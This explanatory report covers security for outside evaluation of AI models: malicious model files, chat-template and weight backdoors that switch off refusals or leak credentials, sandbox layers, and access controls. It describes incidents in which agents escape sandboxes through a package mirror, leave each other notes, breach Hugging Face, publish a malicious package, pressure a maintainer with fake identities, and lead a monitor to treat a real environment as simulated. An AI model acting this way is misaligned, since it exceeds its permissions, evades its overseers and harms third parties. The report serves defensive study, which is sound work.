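In a September 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras, a machine learning framework, and Skops, a library for saving models, because both were meant to load a complete model safely. Both describe the model's structure in JSON, a text format for data. The researchers read the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run any code its author wanted.

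Keras has a "safe mode" that blocks one known way of hiding code in a model. In the first flaw, a model's configuration listed an operating-system function as if it were a layer, and Keras called it. Keras's maintainers then restricted which modules a file could name, but the researchers got around this by using Keras's own internal functions to switch safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode, without warning, when loading files in an older format.

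Two of the Skops flaws let a file pass the safety check under a harmless name and then use a different function. In the third, a feature for generating documentation switched to pickle without a warning to the user. The maintainers of both projects fixed all the flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

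People are still more willing to load a model when the word "safe" is attached. The researchers showed 53 people who had loaded or shared models the same Keras code with safe mode off and on. With it on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

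A 2026 flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the main libraries for loading language models, let an attacker run code on a user's machine with only a malicious configuration file. Transformers can download faster versions of some calculations from Hugging Face's site, and a setting in the configuration file gives their location. According to VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*, an attacker could point that setting at their own repository, and Transformers would download and run the code there even if the user had not turned on `trust_remote_code`, the setting that permits a model's own code to run.

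The flaw entered Transformers in late August 2025, and Hugging Face fixed it in March 2026 with version 5.3.0. Pluto Security, which disclosed it in June, found that an attack also required the optional `kernels` package. Users who followed the usual safety advice were exposed for about six months, and those who have not updated still are.

Some model files also include a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that add hidden instructions when a user's message contains a trigger phrase. Pillar and Fujitsu tested the attack on 18 models and four inference programs. The attack doesn't change the weights, so someone who checks only the weights won't detect it.

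### Loading custom code

A model with a new design may need Python code that the standard libraries do not include, so its publisher puts the code in the same repository as the weights. The Transformers library normally runs this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

Siddiq and colleagues counted how often this happens on five platforms. They looked for repositories with a "custom code" tag or file names that indicate loading code, and reviewed each platform's safeguards as of October 2025.

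| Platform | Repositories | With loading code | Main documented safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | Automatic scans of every upload, warnings, badges for verified organisations |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | A warning after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | A prompt asking whether the user trusts the repository |
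| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | Maintainers review every contribution |

The study puts the total at around 45,000, though the figures in the table add up to 46,097, about 2% of all the repositories. No platform fully sandboxed the code while it ran. Hugging Face's badges confirm who a publisher is but do not mean that anyone has audited the files.

The researchers then traced which of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading and found 67,009. They searched these with three programs that find weak code and one that recognises known malware. On Hugging Face, one of the programs flagged 4.6% of the repositories that contained loading code. About two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization.

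These results show how many repositories could harm a user, but they are weak evidence of how many actually would. The malware scanner flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. Other warnings concerned sloppy code that an attacker may have no way to exploit. The total may also be slightly too high, because a repository can contain a file with one of the listed names and still load without it. But the method can also miss code that a program generates or imports only while running, and the study did not cover companies' private collections.

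Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read extra information about a model. The simplest protection is to leave it off and choose a model that the standard library supports. If that is impossible, the auditor can read the code, pin its version so that it cannot change later, and run it on a machine without valuable data or an internet connection.

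### Starting the container

If the model comes in a container image, a stranger's code runs as soon as the auditor starts the container. The auditor's safety depends on what that code can reach. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape. Ordinary packaging mistakes can expose the host or its owner even without such a flaw.

Leaving outdated libraries in an image is one such mistake. The image keeps the library versions its author installed, along with any security flaws in them. If someone packaged a vulnerable version of Transformers in January 2026, the image still contains the flaw, even though Hugging Face fixed the library in March. The recipient has to replace the library inside the image or ask for a new image. Many people are slow to update even ordinary software. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9.0 fixed a serious flaw, versions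 from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer releases.

Images can also contain passwords that their authors thought they had deleted. An image consists of layers, each recording the changes made by one build step. If the author copies an access key into the image in one step and deletes it in the next, the key remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who has the image can extract it. This mainly endangers the author, but it can also spoil a test, because a model working inside the container might find a key that gives it access to the answers or to an outside service.

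Siddiq and colleagues' results suggest that model publishers make similar mistakes in loading code. One program reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face, its second most common type of finding. The true number is probably much lower, because the program also checks variables with "token" in their names, and in language model code a token is usually a piece of text.

The person who starts a container, not the image, grants it any extra privileges on the host, often by copying a command from the instructions. Some commands start the container in privileged mode, which removes most of its isolation. Others share the host's entire disk with the container, or give it access to the service that controls all containers on the machine. A program with access to that service can start a new container with any privileges.

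Packagers sometimes ask for privileged mode because it is an easy way to make a GPU work. The auditor can usually refuse and give the container access to only the GPU. A container that already has the weights can answer prompts without the internet, so the auditor can also block its connection, which prevents malicious code from downloading more software or sending data out.

### Backdoors in the weights

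A file that contains only numbers can still hold a model that someone has trained to do harm. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using only a public dataset and a rented GPU. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files, the altered model handed over the project's credentials when it encountered the backdoor's trigger. The attack required no malicious code in the model file because the model already had permission to read the project and use tools.

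In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tried a more targeted change on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters. The model looks up stored values in a large memory table as it reads, and a small group of weights controls how those values enter the rest of the calculation. The researchers trained only those weights, which make up 0.019% of the model, so that a nonsense phrase would switch off the model's refusals.

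They made one altered version for each of two sets of harmful requests, and measured how often the model gave genuinely harmful answers:

| Model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with the trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, without the trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with the trigger | 47.8% | 64% |

Without the trigger, the altered model failed on one of the 115 HarmBench requests and the original failed on two, so the altered model would have done at least as well on an ordinary safety test. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original got 87.

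Someone with their own copy of the model would not need a backdoor to remove its refusals. The backdoor is more useful against a company that downloads the altered model and offers it to customers. The company would see normal refusals in its tests, but anyone who knew the trigger could bypass them.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft planted a backdoor with an even smaller change, altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons without retraining the model. In one example, a change of date caused the model to download and run an attacker's program during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. All three demonstrations assume that the attacker can alter the weights and that the victim then accepts the altered copy.

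### Why ordinary testing misses them

Testers can only see a backdoor's effect if one of their prompts sets it off. The trigger in Fogel and colleagues' main experiment had three capital letters and four digits. Even a tester who somehow knew this format and tried 100,000 different combinations would have little chance of including the right one:

100,000 ÷ (26³ × 10⁴) ≈ 0.06%

Other triggers don't depend on any particular text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email the conversation out in 75% of trials. Tests with short prompts would not trigger it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE planted the same backdoor in five models and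 used a general concept as the trigger, which leaves defenders no suspicious phrase to search for.

A recipient can also activate a backdoor by customizing the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) covers an attack on image models that does nothing until a user adapts the model to a new task. The trigger worked 0.1% of the time before adaptation, no more often than in a clean model, and about 99% of the time afterwards. Two of the six defences the researchers tried rated every poisoned model as clean. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The length-based backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

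Microsoft and NVIDIA gave the general reason in an October 2026 paper on open-weight models: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

A recipient who has the weights can also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that uses three signs. Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of the data used to plant the backdoor, show unusual attention to the trigger, and often react to an incomplete version of it. In some models, a single token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search much easier than the calculation above suggests.

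Microsoft reports that the scanner worked well, with few false alarms, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models are far bigger. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed answer, so a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

### What a file scan can prove

A file scanner searches for known signs of malicious code without running the model. A match gives the recipient good reason to stop and investigate. A clean result means only that the scanner found none of the signs it checks for.

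With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested the site's scanners by uploading their own attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. One scanner also missed a malicious pickle file because of its extension. The site marked some harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a custom function. Of the 53 people in the survey, 39 said that a site with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model.

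*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer. Loading or running a model normally involves a small and predictable set of actions, so the tool raises an alarm when a model does something else, such as starting an unexpected program. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks and raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face.

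This can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but only if the malicious code acts during the test. The program behind the fake OpenAI model checked whether it was running in a sandbox or a virtual machine, and similar code could stay inactive until it reached a real user's computer. The method also does not check for backdoors that affect only the model's answers.

### What signatures and provenance records can prove

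A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher first computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes, and then signs it with a private key that nobody else should have:

h = hash(file)

s = sign(private key, h)

The recipient computes the hash h from the downloaded file and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature s. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If an attacker has changed even one weight, the check fails.

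Fogel and colleagues built a checker of this kind, which accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the version with their backdoor. The signed list has to cover every file, because a checker that examined only the memory table would have missed this attack, which left the table unchanged.

A signature does not show that the publisher's model was safe when it was signed. The check still succeeds if someone planted a backdoor during training or used a stolen private key to sign a malicious model. Recipients also need a reliable way to get the public key, because an impostor can sign a fake model with a key of their own. An auditor who works directly with a developer can get the key or the hash through a separate channel, which makes tampering in transit easy to detect.

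Public downloads are harder to verify because many people use copies that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned. These changes alter the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The person who made the new version can sign it, but the recipient then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

A provenance record can help by showing where a model came from, such as the base model, data and training code its maker used. The publisher's name may not reveal this. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, while others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own. A signature on the record shows who made the statements in it, but not whether they are true.

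If the record names a base model, the recipient can subtract the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_new − W_base

Microsoft recommends comparing a model's weights with those of its base model before deployment and after every update, because a backdoor like Microsoft's makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the base model. It would probably reveal less about a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning, because those changes would be spread through the weights like legitimate ones.

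Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's provenance before they test its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. That order makes sense because test results for one file are weak evidence about another file with the same name. But a verified file still needs testing, and a model that acts as an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, in case both checks miss something.

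## How well do sandboxes hold when a capable model runs inside them?

A model from an honest developer, in a file free of malicious code, can still do damage if it works as an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to finish a task. People usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. When a sandbox blocks an ordinary program, the program stops or crashes, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

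### Layers of isolation

A sandbox can consist of one barrier or several, and each protects against something different.

| Layer | What an escape has to defeat | What the layer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The operating system's rules on which files and functions a program may use | Almost no speed, but someone has to write rules that fit the program |
| Container | The host's kernel | Almost no speed, and it starts in about a second |
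| Virtual machine | Its own kernel, then the hypervisor, the program that simulates a computer for it | Reserved memory, a slower start, more work to connect a GPU |
| Separate network | The firewall, or any server that can talk to both sides | No downloads, web searches or online services |
| Physically separate machine | The people who carry files in and out, or very unusual hardware attacks | Extra hardware, updates by hand, no remote work |

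Containers are a common way to sandbox agents, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues. The weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel, in which programs can call several hundred functions that could contain a flaw.

An agent that takes over the kernel of a virtual machine controls only a simulated computer. To reach the real one, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers far fewer functions to attack than a kernel does. Claude.ai uses gVisor (Willison, 2026), a middle option between a virtual machine and a container that shares the host's kernel. gVisor handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel, which slows down programs that make many such requests.

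The first three layers protect the host machine. They don't protect anything outside it if the agent has an open internet connection, so an operator also needs to control the agent's network access.

Operators can combine layers, for example by putting a container inside a virtual machine on a separate network. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an agent gets through all three is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

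If an agent has an independent 1% chance of getting through each of three layers, it has a one in a million chance of getting through all of them. But if a server accepts requests from inside the container and has its own internet connection, an agent that takes control of that server bypasses all three layers. The chance of an escape is then at least the chance of taking control of the server.

### Why GPUs and package downloads open holes

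A program that uses a GPU has to communicate with the GPU's driver, a large piece of software that runs with kernel privileges. Containers use the host's driver, so a flaw in it can let a program escape even a well-configured container. An operator can give a virtual machine its own GPU, but the virtual machine then controls a physical device that can read and write memory directly, and the host depends on a separate hardware feature to confine that device. Setting this up is fiddly, which is one reason packagers resort to privileged mode.

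Operators of agents can often avoid the problem because the model needs a GPU but its tools usually don't. They can run the model on one machine and carry out its commands on another, with only text passing between them.

Package downloads are harder to avoid. Many tasks require software that isn't in the sandbox, but giving an agent full internet access to install a library would defeat the purpose of the sandbox. The usual compromise is a package mirror, an internal server that fetches software from public sites and keeps copies. The sandbox connects to the mirror, which connects to the internet. But a mirror is complicated software that has to interpret whatever requests the agent sends it, and a flaw in it may let the agent use the mirror's internet connection.

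### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size on ExploitGym, in which models look for software flaws and try to build working attacks on them. It had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages. The models got out through the server that supplied those packages, which OpenAI's later technical report identifies as Artifactory, a mirror that OpenAI hosted itself.

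Agents had been misusing it for two months, in training as well as in tests:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package server, and began leaving each other notes on it | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access at around this time |
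| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Traced a security alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Generated so much traffic that the server failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server with tighter settings, reported the flaw to its maker, and resumed hacking tests |

The rebuild closed the routes that OpenAI had found but kept a complicated server that took requests from the agents and could reach the internet. Agents were online again on July 8, the day after testing resumed. On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. The firewall blocked one of them from connecting directly to the internet, but that agent reached the internet through the package server.

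The agents were looking for ExploitGym's solutions and reasoned that Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. At Hugging Face, the boundary between the datasets that users upload and the servers that process them failed. On July 11, agents began running their own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters.

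By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain hacking challenges and solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

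Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the intrusion began, and was triggered by a different escape. In that escape, agents had broken out of a container on the package server through a publicly known flaw in the shared kernel, taken over the host machine, and moved into OpenAI's cloud systems. On July 20, investigators at the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

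OpenAI then moved its research containers into lightweight virtual machines and removed the package server from that environment. High-risk tests now have two independent layers of network control. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

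OpenAI estimates that its new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff did receive an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than better detection does.

The test's design also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other.

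### Two cases with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure the same month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. The agents worked inside virtual machines. AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools.

In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

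No agent broke out of the virtual machines or tried to. They didn't need to, because the internet connection was already open. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

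Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed are closer to what a small auditor might face, because they happened in an outside partner's test environment. Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because the partner had misconfigured the environment. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

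Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript also failed to flag the attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

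Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner had cut off internet access as intended.

OpenAI describes its own incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents, but each of these conditions is common on its own in hacking tests. AISI's agents also left each other notes, and errors in some of AISI's prompts made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that, a day before disclosing the breach, OpenAI had described a separate escape in which a pre-release model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

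### How often models use a hole

To measure how often its models break out of sandboxes, Anthropic runs them in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened, with something outside that would help the model finish its task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

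These percentages count only cases where the model used what it found. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of such scenarios. The newer models are much less likely to misuse what they find there.

Even a low rate matters when a test runs many times, because risk accumulates across runs as it does across holders of the weights. If a model uses a particular hole in 3.1% of independent runs, the chance of at least one use passes 50% after about 22 runs and reaches 96% after 100. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of one third to about 1.3%, which still gives a 74% chance of at least one case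 in 100 runs. Agents that share notes, as OpenAI's did, increase the risk further because each can use what another discovers.

The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates in ordinary work are probably much lower. But the rates may be higher in some outside tests. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. In addition, evaluators often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, or ask for a version without them. Anthropic's figures are for models with their safety training intact, so they may be far too low for altered copies.

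### What this means for a smaller organisation

OpenAI had monitoring software, on-call staff and two months of warnings. An auditor with ten employees will have less of all three and should assume that nobody will notice an escape while it is happening, so its best protection is a barrier that works without monitoring.

Small organisations have some advantages in sandboxing a model. OpenAI ran a package server because many research projects needed software at unpredictable times. An auditor who runs one test can install everything beforehand and then disconnect the machine. Small organisations also tend to have fewer shared services, which leaves fewer servers that an agent could use to get out of the sandbox.

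Holding the weights also makes it easier to isolate the sandbox. When a developer hosts the model, the sandbox needs a connection to the developer's service. Someone with their own copy can run the model and its tools on the same closed network, with no outside connection. An escaped agent could then reach the weights, so they belong on a different machine from the tools. Limits on outgoing data would slow down an agent trying to copy the weights, just as they slow down a human thief.

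AISI has released free sandboxing plugins and a free benchmark, introduced in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, that measures whether a model can break out of a container. A model that does well on the benchmark should run inside a virtual machine.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a list of practices. By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and verify it before each evaluation. Before starting, they should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. This is a lot of work for a small team, but a short script that tries to contact outside addresses from inside the sandbox is easy to write and would probably have caught the partner's mistake.

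A small organisation also has more to lose if its agent attacks a third party. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer fraud law. An auditor in the same position would have much less money for a legal defence.

### Work that involves no agent

Many outside researchers have little reason to worry about a model escaping its sandbox. A model only computes numbers from other numbers, so however capable it is, it cannot open a file or contact a server unless a program executes its output as commands. Fine-tuning and reading activations, the main methods in the alignment and interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, need no such program. For work like that, code hidden in the model's files endangers the host more than the model's behaviour does, and strict containment of agents would add work for little benefit.

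The reply is weaker for the tests that governments and developers now care about most, because an evaluator can't find out whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack without giving it tools and something to attack. Researchers can also end up executing a model's output without intending to. Many programming benchmarks score an answer by running the code the model wrote. A researcher who studies activations may ask a coding agent to write the analysis scripts, and that agent then has a command line on the machine that holds the weights. It is therefore more useful to check whether anything on the machine executes a model's output than to rely on what the project is called.

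### Minimum setups

A researcher can read a model's activations on one machine with a GPU. The researcher verifies the files, loads the weights from a data-only format, and runs the model in an ordinary container with GPU access, no special privileges and no network. A person copies out the result files. If the researcher wants help from a coding agent, it can write the scripts on another computer, using a small public model as a stand-in. The researcher then reads the scripts before running them on the real model.

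**Running a benchmark.** The same setup works if the benchmark consists of questions and written answers. If scoring involves running code the model wrote, the evaluator should run it in a separate virtual machine with no GPU or network access, and delete that machine after each task. All the libraries the code needs should be installed in advance. The correct answers and the scoring program should stay outside the machine, where the code cannot read or change them.

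**Testing an agent.** This needs the most preparation, and the following is a reasonable minimum even for a small team:

1. Run the model on one machine and its tools in a virtual machine on another. The link between them should carry only text, and passwords and access keys should stay out of the tools' machine.
2. Put both machines, and anything the agent is meant to attack, on a network with no physical connection to the internet or the office. Install all software in advance instead of running a package mirror. If the developer hosts the model, allow a connection to that service and nothing else.
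3. Start each run from a fresh copy of the virtual machine, with no storage that two runs can both write to. This removes the obvious places for agents to leave each other notes.
4. Before each batch, run a script that tries to reach outside addresses, and check that every task has a legitimate solution.
5. List in the prompt what the agent may and may not touch. Anthropic advises writing this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false.
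6. Use a monitor that compares the agent's actions with that list and stops the run when they don't match. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours, so either someone has to be on call overnight or the run needs a time limit that ends it before staff go home.

Some tests need live internet access. For these, Anthropic and the outside evaluators decide case by case whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond what the test allows. A team without live monitoring can't do this and should leave those tests to a team that has it.

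## Which access controls fit which kind of outside work?

Access controls restrain the people who use the model by limiting who can log in, what they can reach and for how long, while a sandbox restrains the model itself. Someone who only needs the model's answers to a list of questions poses different risks from someone who wants to retrain it. A developer that applies the strictest controls to everybody will get little outside work done.

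### Seven risks of letting evaluators in

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a framework in May 2026 that matches controls to kinds of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Google funded the work, and it also develops AI models and decides which outsiders may examine them. The framework covers closed models and private evaluators, but not open-weight models or government regulators.

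It names seven risks, listed here with the examples that Hurel and colleagues give:

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | A former Google employee, charged with stealing details of its AI data centres |
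| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, an open model that its maker fine-tuned on malware data |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards with crafted inputs | An email with hidden instructions that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | The LLaMA leak |
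| Credential compromise | An attacker uses an evaluator's login | Logins stolen from a chatbot supplier, which opened its customers' sales records |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period | A contractor's unprotected folder of instructions for fine-tuning Anthropic's models |

Weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, is a possible result of the other seven.

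Few of these examples involve an evaluator. Two fit their categories badly, because the open folder was a configuration mistake and someone posted LLaMA on 4chan deliberately. Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the main culprits in model theft, which leaves out trusted recipients who leak models on purpose, as happened with both LLaMA and Mistral's model.

### How the risk changes with the access

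The centre of the framework is a matrix that rates each kind of access against each risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps noticeably, and low means that it helps a little or indirectly. These are five of the eight rows, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating:

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
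|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| The servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

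Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest kind. It lets someone change a model's internals, for example to train away refusals or plant a backdoor. Such changes affect everyone who later uses that copy of the model, whereas a successful prompt attack ends with the conversation.

Much of this risk depends on whether the altered copy reaches customers. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, the changes cannot corrupt the product customers use. The evaluator can still misuse the copy if fine-tuning has removed its refusals.

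Even output-only access carries some risk, because someone can distill a model using only its outputs, and prompts are the usual way to get past safeguards. Evaluators are often asked to find such prompts, and those who succeed end up with a list of working attacks that also needs to be protected.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and open to change. Nobody has measured how often evaluators' access leads to theft or misuse. The ratings also don't account for how much damage an attack would do. Prompting is rated high for safety bypass and reading internals is rated high for theft, even though a developer can block a prompt but cannot recover stolen weights.

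The matrix works better as a checklist than as a score, because some entries look wrong. It has no persistence rating for reading internals, although a researcher whose login still works a month later could copy the weights then. Hurel and colleagues also place prompting among the least risky kinds of access overall, yet the row for tools and outside connections has ratings in only two columns.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

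Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave a small group of companies access to find flaws in their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. A source showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

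According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that they guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the hackers had reached Mercor through a program called LiteLLM. A weakness at one supplier had thus helped expose a second supplier's data, which helped the group misuse a third supplier's login. FABRIC's package for running language models also includes LiteLLM.

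The news accounts describe people using the model on servers they did not control. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* mentions copied weights, so the headline word "leaked" is misleading if it suggests that the weights got out. Anthropic told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes The Verge as reporting that the group had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

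Because the weights stayed on the servers, Anthropic could shut the group out once it knew which account to close.

### Controls on people and accounts

Hurel and colleagues sort controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones. They make the developer responsible for every technical control and both sides responsible for every contractual one.

Vetting reduces the chance that a dishonest person or a careless organisation gets access. A developer can screen the evaluator's staff and inspect its security before the work starts. The inspection should include its test environments, since Anthropic traced several of its models' break-ins to a partner's misconfigured setup. But vetting relies on people's past records and gets harder with more people. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across about 40 companies.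 If 2,000 people each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its task requires. Someone testing refusals, for example, needs one model's outputs and no training records. This limits the damage from other failures, because a stolen login gives the thief only that login's permissions. The control fails when a developer grants broad permissions to save time, or relies on nobody knowing where something is. Under least privilege, the Mythos group's guess should have been useless unless the contractor's account had permission to use that model. Least privilege also hampers exploratory research, because an evaluator who notices something odd may need access that nobody planned for.

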